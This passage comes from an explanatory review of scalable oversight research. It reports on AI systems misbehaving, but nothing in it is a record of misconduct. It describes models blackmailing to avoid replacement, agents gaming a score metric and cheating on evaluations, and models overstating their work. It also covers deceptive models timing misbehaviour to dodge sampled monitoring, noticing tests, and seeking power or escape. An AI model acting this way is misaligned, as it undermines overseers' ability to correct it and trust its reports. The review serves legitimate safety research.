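Suppose one critique scores 3.0 and criticizes two passages, and another scores 2.2 and criticizes four. If w is 0.2, the first wins 3.4 to 3.0. If w is 0.5, the second wins 4.2 to 4.0. The researchers did not know which setting would produce the best labels for training, and it was too expensive to collect feedback and train a separate model for each one.

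Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques produced more complete critiques than contractors working alone, with fewer imaginary bugs and quibbles than CriticGPT produced by itself. But the edited critiques were no more complete than CriticGPT's own, so people contributed mainly by removing bad points.

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless," most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor who reviewed the answer with the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first covers only answers that the critic had flagged. Still, a critic that can find answers rated too highly could help a company decide which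 labels to recheck.

### One level of assistance

Both studies stopped after one level of assistance. People trained a critic and used its critiques to judge summaries or code, but did not use that critic to help train a more advanced assistant. McAleese and colleagues called their approach "only the first step of recursive reward modeling" and did not know when a second step would be appropriate or whether critiques would work for it.

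Neither study trained a new policy on labels from people who had received help. Saunders and colleagues wanted to estimate how useful critiques would be for training without doing it. McAleese and colleagues wrote that the ideal test would train one policy with assisted labels and another without, then compare the code the two policies wrote. They considered this too expensive and assumed that if contractors caught more bugs, the resulting policy would be better.

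They also said this might be wrong, because a critic can remove some human biases while adding new ones, and a consistent bias in the labels can make the policy worse.

### When people trust the model too much

Other researchers found that help from a model did not always improve people's judgments. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people two-choice questions about subjects such as law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. The model's answers were correct 75% of the time, and participants knew that most were correct. In the first study, 192 people discussed questions with a model. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have reached by always accepting the model's original answer. In the second study, 106 people read an answer from GPT-4 and spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also got a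 list of things to check, written by GPT-4. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, not a significant difference.

After doing their own research, participants were more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people took any evidence for one of the model's claims as support for its final answer. Ten people who did the same research without seeing any AI answers were also right 73% of the time.

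The second study was a weak test of trained critics because GPT-4 had not been trained to give this kind of help, and experts thought only about 40% of its suggested questions were likely to guide a non-expert's research productively. In the first study, people who saw arguments for both answers were more accurate when the model was wrong, but not more accurate overall. This suggests that seeing the case against an answer may help more than getting a list of questions to research.

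But the studies do raise the standard for assistance. Assisted people should do better than they would by accepting whatever the model says, as well as better than people working alone. A 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues found that people using a language model beat both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found signs that, on factual questions, people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and relied on the model when they did not. The advantage this gives them shrinks as models learn more of what people know. People reviewing an automated researcher's work would also probably expect the work to be right, as the participants in these studies did.

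### Objections to assisted evaluation

Some tasks may remain too hard to judge even with a capable assistant. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* describes a hypothetical AI system that can predict biological processes in detail but cannot explain them. If it designed a drug, neither people nor their assistant could tell whether the drug was safe. Clinical trials would miss side effects that took many years to appear. Leike accepted that recursive reward modeling would not work well here unless it was safe to learn from real-world results.

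He answered that OpenAI needed the method only for alignment research, which he believed was easier to evaluate than to produce. If it were not, he argued, anyone who solved alignment could not convince others that the solution worked. That would be bad for human researchers too, but his argument does not show that alignment research is easy enough to evaluate.

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he described a related problem that he did not know how to solve. A model may be better than its trainers at telling which level a task belongs to. If it recognizes a level 4 task while the evaluators have only enough help for level 3, it can misbehave without getting caught.

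Filan was concerned that training might reward critiques that only sound good. People would then use those critiques to train the next critic, and become even better at finding criticisms that sounded good to them. Leike called this an important and valid concern. He proposed measuring the effect by deliberately training a deceptive model and checking whether assisted evaluators caught it. This test would provide useful evidence, but only about forms of deception that researchers had managed to produce.

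### Can the automated researcher be trusted?

A deceptive model could also do good research while people were checking it. Leike told Filan that a smart system might present its results in a way that led people to adopt techniques that gave it more power. Researchers would have to tell this system apart from one that was honestly trying to help, even if both produced work that looked good.

For this, he wanted "validation methods," tests kept out of training so that models would not directly learn to pass them. One was interpretability research, which might reveal a hidden plan inside the network. He thought researchers might be able to solve alignment without understanding models' internal workings, but that it would be "crazy" not to try to understand them.

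In the December 2022 essay, Leike also replied that if developers have a reward function they can trust in new situations, they can notice when a model pursues the wrong goal and retrain it. He wanted every highly capable system to have some chance of being supervised at any time, even after release. How well this works depends on how often the model misbehaves. Suppose people check a random 1% of its tasks and catch every problem in the tasks they check. They have about a 63% chance of catching a model that misbehaves on 100 tasks, but a 1% chance of catching one that waits for a single important opportunity. Leike acknowledged that high-stakes uses would also need protection against the first unsafe action.

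The plan also seems to require an aligned AI system before it can produce one. Filan pointed out that a system useful for alignment research must be creative, plan ahead and understand how AI systems go wrong, and that these abilities could make it dangerous. He asked what problems would be left for such a system to solve if OpenAI could already align it. OpenAI had raised a similar worry when it listed the plan's limitations, saying that the least capable models able to help might already be too dangerous if they were not properly aligned.

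Leike replied that this was an empirical question. Researchers could measure how good a model was at deceiving people or copying itself out of the company's computers, and compare this with how much it helped their research. He thought a model could be useful well before it was dangerous. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, he gave the example of a system that proves mathematical theorems. A simple program can check each proof, so people do not have to trust the system that wrote it.

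That example is convincing for mathematics, but most alignment research does not come with a proof. Leike thought that choosing better problems could make alignment research much more effective, but he also wrote that this was probably the part he would least like to entrust to models. This caution is hard to reconcile with automating 99.9% of the work. OpenAI could leave the choice of problems to people, but they might struggle to keep up with the system's output.

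Another objection was that an automated alignment researcher could also make AI systems more capable. Leike expected companies to automate capabilities research anyway. He argued that equal help would benefit alignment more because far fewer people worked on it. Suppose there are 100 alignment researchers and 1,000 capabilities researchers. If automation adds the equivalent of 10,000 workers to each group, the groups become almost equal. If it instead makes everyone ten times as productive, the capabilities researchers still do ten times as much work. Leike's argument depends on something closer to the first case, in which a company gives alignment a large share of its computing power.

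### Why OpenAI also studied generalization

If people cannot judge a task even with assistance, a model would have to generalize correctly from feedback on easier tasks. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike was reluctant to depend on this generalization. He was comfortable with a reward model that learned from a random sample of tasks and scored the rest, because the tasks were of the same kind. But he thought people who relied on generalization instead of checking what a system did would be "flying blind" and might discover too late that the generalization had stopped working.

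By July 2023, he had a more limited use for it. He told Filan that researchers could supervise a model on the easy parts of a problem, improve how well it generalized to the difficult parts, and use the result as a cross-check where they feared deception. For example, people might approve a complicated program with a critic's help, while a model trained only on simple programs classifies it as unsafe. The disagreement would give them a reason to recheck the program, although agreement would not prove it safe.

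The Superalignment team studied a version of this called weak-to-strong generalization and published a paper on it in December 2023. Recchia and colleagues describe this research as testing whether a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can become more capable than the weaker model. The weaker model stands in for a person supervising a system smarter than they are. If its labels are right 80% of the time, a strong model that copies them exactly will also be right 80% of the time, but one that infers what the labels were meant to convey could do better.

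The two methods can work together, since a critic might raise the accuracy of the labels to 90% before the strong model learns from them. Weak-to-strong experiments are also easier to run, because a second model supplies the labels instead of paid contractors. But researchers can measure whether the strong model has improved only on tasks where they know the right answers, and they don't know them for much of the alignment research that Leike hoped to automate.

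## Anthropic's work on tasks without reliable grades, 2024–2026

Leike joined Anthropic in 2024 and kept working on the same problem. In a July 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he described it as sorting outputs into good and bad without access to the right answers (Leike, 2024). Examples include judging whether a statement is true, or whether someone came to harm during an agent's long series of actions. He cared most about judging whether a piece of alignment research was good.

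He also reported mixed results from his time at OpenAI. In the weak-to-strong experiments, strong models clearly outperformed their weak teachers on a range of language tasks, but only slightly on reward modeling. CriticGPT helped people find bugs, but when they judged whether whole programs were correct without running them, the improvement was too small to rule out chance. It therefore remained unclear whether even one level of assistance would produce better training labels.

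Another experiment was designed to make the work itself easier to judge. One model learned to solve grade-school math problems in a way that a small checking model would accept, while a "sneaky" model learned to write wrong solutions that the same checker would accept. As training went on, people who had 45 seconds per solution got better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Ordinary training for correct answers made them worse at it. However, the model trained to convince the checker solved far fewer problems than it could have.

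### Hard fuzzy tasks

Leike distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, defines a crisp task as one with a clear test of success, such as proving a theorem. A fuzzy task has no such test, and experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, most people can tell whether a photo shows a bus, even though they could not write down a rule for it. Fuzzy tasks are difficult when people's judgment is systematically wrong, as it can be when they assess a research idea or decide what an experiment implies.

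In his January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*, Leike wrote that Anthropic's scalable oversight research had focused on hard fuzzy tasks for "a good chunk of 2025" without making much progress. He did not really know why, but his best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which the team had labels do not benefit from reasoning, so its techniques could not help. For example, a reader may know at once which of two stories is more moving, and a page of argument might not make that judgment more accurate.

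Judging a research plan probably benefits from reasoning, because some flaws become apparent only when someone works through the experiment. If Leike's guess is right, the team may have tested its methods on the wrong tasks, and the disappointing results are weak evidence of how the methods would work on research. The guess is hard to check because doing so would require a fuzzy task that has reliable labels and benefits from reasoning.

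Leike did not think this had to prevent Anthropic from automating alignment research. Researchers had already found ways to measure progress in several areas. In others, they could write a rubric, let models optimize against it, and revise it until it was hard to exploit. Models could also try many ideas that a researcher with better taste would skip, then repeat the most interesting experiments to confirm the results. He said decisions about taste took up a very small part of his team's time.

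That last point is weaker than it sounds, because a decision that takes an hour can determine how a team spends the next six months. Leike wrote in 2022 that choosing problems was probably the part of the work he would least like to leave to models.

### Performance gap recovered

One of the measures Leike relied on is called performance gap recovered, or PGR. Researchers use it when a weak model teaches a strong one and they know the right answers:

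PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is what the strong model scores when trained on the right answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 84% and the best possible score is 90%, the PGR is 24/30, or 0.8. A student that scores the same as its teacher has a PGR of 0.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt to have models improve the performance gap recovered (PGR). Two researchers spent seven days adjusting known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, sharing their findings and sending their results to a server that returned a score. They reached 0.97 for about $18,000. Their best method scored 0.94 on math problems and 0.47 on coding problems that they had not worked on. When Anthropic tried the method on Claude Sonnet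 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement.

Some of the agents gamed the measure. One found that the most common answer to a math problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. Another ran the code it was supposed to judge and read off the result. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. Its researchers could catch them because they understood what the agents had done, but Anthropic warned that future methods might be much harder to interpret.

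Nobody can calculate a PGR for a task whose right answers are unknown. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) worked around this by using a stronger model as the expert. In one experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to write 1,000-word plans for alignment experiments, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the plans and explained its grades. PGR here measured how much of the possible improvement over Haiku's original performance the training achieved.

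The method resembles basic reward modeling with online feedback, except that the reward model learned from the expert's written comments and grades instead of comparisons. The method recovered the whole gap, 18 points on the expert's scale, with a tenth of the expert feedback that direct training would have used. When the grader was a copy of Haiku with no training on expert feedback, it recovered 39% of the gap before the Haiku being trained began to exploit the grader's mistakes.

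The expert's comments mattered as well as the grades. In a second experiment, on short stories, a reward model that learned only from numerical grades became exploitable within 200 training steps after every update. The result is useful because expert time is scarce in alignment research. But the "expert" was another language model, and the experiment on plans shows only that Haiku learned to write plans that Opus graded highly. Ye and Benton deliberately studied cases where an expert can still judge the work but lacks the time to judge all of it.

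### One model probes and another judges

Anthropic relies on automated auditing for its production models. Researchers give an auditing agent a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web or a shutdown that the model being tested can prevent only by harming people. The agent interacts with that model and tries to make it misbehave. A separate model then reads the transcript and judges the tested model's behavior. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike called this method very imperfect but the best available measure of alignment.

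The auditing agent does much the same job as the assistant in Leike's 2018 example, which looked for the largest weakness in a plan. The main difference is who decides whether the weakness is real.

| Step | 2018 proposal | Automated auditing |
|---|---|---|
| Producing the behavior | The agent attempts its task | The target responds to an auditing agent in a scenario |
| Looking for problems | An assistant agent reports to the user | The auditing agent tries to provoke misbehavior |
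| Giving the verdict | The user, who can overrule the assistant | A judge model |
| Using the verdict | It trains the reward model | It tells researchers how aligned the target is and whether a remedy worked |
| Checking the helpers | The user judged their work in an earlier round | People can read the transcripts, though Claude now does most of the reading |

The 2018 proposal also let users delegate more over time, but users still gave the feedback at every level. In automated auditing, a person who never opens a transcript sees only a score, which will not show a blind spot that the judge model shares with the target.

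The audits have been useful so far. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was much more aligned than the models Anthropic had released that May. In tests, earlier models had been willing to blackmail people to avoid being replaced. Anthropic addressed this kind of behavior with some additional training data, including artificially generated data for the reward model, and Leike reported that its rate had been essentially zero since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

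A model may behave well only because it recognizes that it is being tested. Anthropic found and removed a dataset that was making Opus 4.5 more likely to notice tests. The final model noticed tests less often and misbehaved less. Leike concluded that awareness of being tested explained only a small part of the improvement.

All of this happened while people could still understand the transcripts. Leike expected that once they no longer could, the work would feel like "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust."

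### Hubinger's case that the hard part is untested

In November 2025, Evan Hubinger published the essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He had analyzed recursive reward modeling in 2020 and was by then leading a team at Anthropic that tests the company's alignment methods for weaknesses. He expected researchers to succeed if they only had to train away misbehavior that people can easily detect. He thought it would be harder to oversee a system smarter than its overseers, because they would have no reliable way to tell whether a verdict was right.

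He did not think researchers had met this problem yet. Models already help people read long transcripts, but he said this was because there was so much material, and people could still understand any part of it. By that account, the help Anthropic gets from models saves labor but has not yet had to include judgments that people can't make themselves.

Hubinger supported building an automated alignment researcher but gave several reasons for people to keep working on the hardest problems. People would probably still have to do much of the research when those problems arrived, and aligning the automated researcher might itself require solving some of them. People who had never worked on the problems could not tell the system what to do or how well it was doing. A company in a race might not have time to wait for the system's answers.

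Leike and Hubinger both say that nobody has tested oversight of superhuman systems, according to Transformer, and so does Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organization Redwood Research. Leike is more willing than Hubinger to rely on an automated researcher to solve the problem, partly because it would need only human-level ability and alignment researchers should be able to follow its work.

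In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Greenblatt writes that current models exaggerate what they have done, leave out problems and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on harder or larger tasks. If he is right, an automated researcher's reports would be least reliable on the work that is hardest for people to check.

### An agent that writes a research paper

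One of the two examples in the 2018 proposal was an agent that runs experiments and writes a research paper, which another agent reviews. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents could do this. It used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. One was about the personas language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. The findings were not public, so the agents could not look them up.

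Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate computing budget. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents handled all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas were reasonable and resembled the original authors' early approaches. But the agents struggled when an idea did not work immediately. The agent working on tabular data tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. It then wrote a paper arguing that no approach of this kind could work, a conclusion that one of the original authors called "a huge leap."

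Both agents had AI reviewers, including one that saw only the finished paper. That reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside reviewing tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts. Both used less than half of their model budget.

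The AI reviewers seem to have been better at finding flaws than the agents were at fixing them, which fits Assumption 2. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. The AI reviewers were also milder than the experts, usually giving a "weak reject." Nobody trained the agents on the reviews, so the study measured what current models could do and did not test recursive reward modeling.

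The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. The graders had also answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the study's leaders were already known to doubt that AI systems would soon improve themselves rapidly. They repeated the tabular-data experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software, and saw similar problems. That agent did find a real dataset to work with, but it spent its whole model budget in just over two days.

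### Agents that could measure their success

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 research fixes for ten faults for which tests already existed, such as deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to attempts to bypass safety training. For each fault, five agents looked for ways to retrain a small model. Each training run took about 30 minutes, and a separate program then scored the result on three to five tests.

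For each test, the program calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the new method had covered. It combined the fractions from n tests with a geometric mean, the nth root of their product, so an agent had to improve on every test to score above zero. If a method covers 40% of the distance on two tests and none on a third, the ordinary average is 27% but the geometric mean is zero. The program also disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

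For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved the model's result on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and nearly always reduced the fault in automated audits. For seven of the faults, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal for all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average.

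That comparison favors the agents. The researchers could not revise their proposals after seeing a result, whereas each search produced roughly 150 scored methods, and the best of 150 noisy scores will be partly luck. Of 1,601 attempts, the researchers excluded 39 for cheating. In most of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% in an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. Because Sonnet 5 was optimizing the audit score directly, a high score is weaker evidence of alignment. Sonnet 5 may have found data that raises the judge model's scores without improving behavior elsewhere.

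### Why the results differed

Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so the model's general ability does not explain the difference. Chen and colleagues' agents found out half an hour later if an idea was bad. With 150 attempts, they did not need to recognize a good idea in advance. The agents writing papers had to decide, without a score, whether a failed experiment meant that the idea was wrong or that the experiment was too small. Their reviewers raised many objections, and the agents treated the fatal ones much like the minor ones.

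The studies also judged success differently. A conference paper needs a new and interesting finding, whereas the other agents only had to raise their scores, and they mostly did so by adapting published techniques. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on an earlier paper. The studies also differed in software, time and number of agents, so comparing them is not a controlled test.

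Before the agents started in the second study, people had done much of the fuzzy work by deciding which faults mattered and which tests measured them. This choice affected the result, since the agents' methods did not generalize when they had only one test to optimize. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this approach does not help with a fault nobody has a test for, including one that first appears in a more capable model.

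The two results fit Leike's January prediction fairly well. Agents can already do some alignment research when people have found a way to measure it, even though hard fuzzy tasks remain unsolved. But somebody still has to judge whether the measurements together show that a new model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this judgment is a hard fuzzy task, and that recursive reward modeling may not solve it.

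One reason is that the smaller questions are fuzzy too, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about a real one. Dividing the question still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question whether that is true. The other reason is that the pieces are not independent. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 20% chance of being false, and are wrong exactly when it is false, the chance is 20%.

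An assistant that checked each paper separately might find nothing wrong with any of them. The user could train another assistant to look for shared assumptions but, as with hidden bugs, finding none would not settle whether the ten papers counted as ten pieces of evidence or one.
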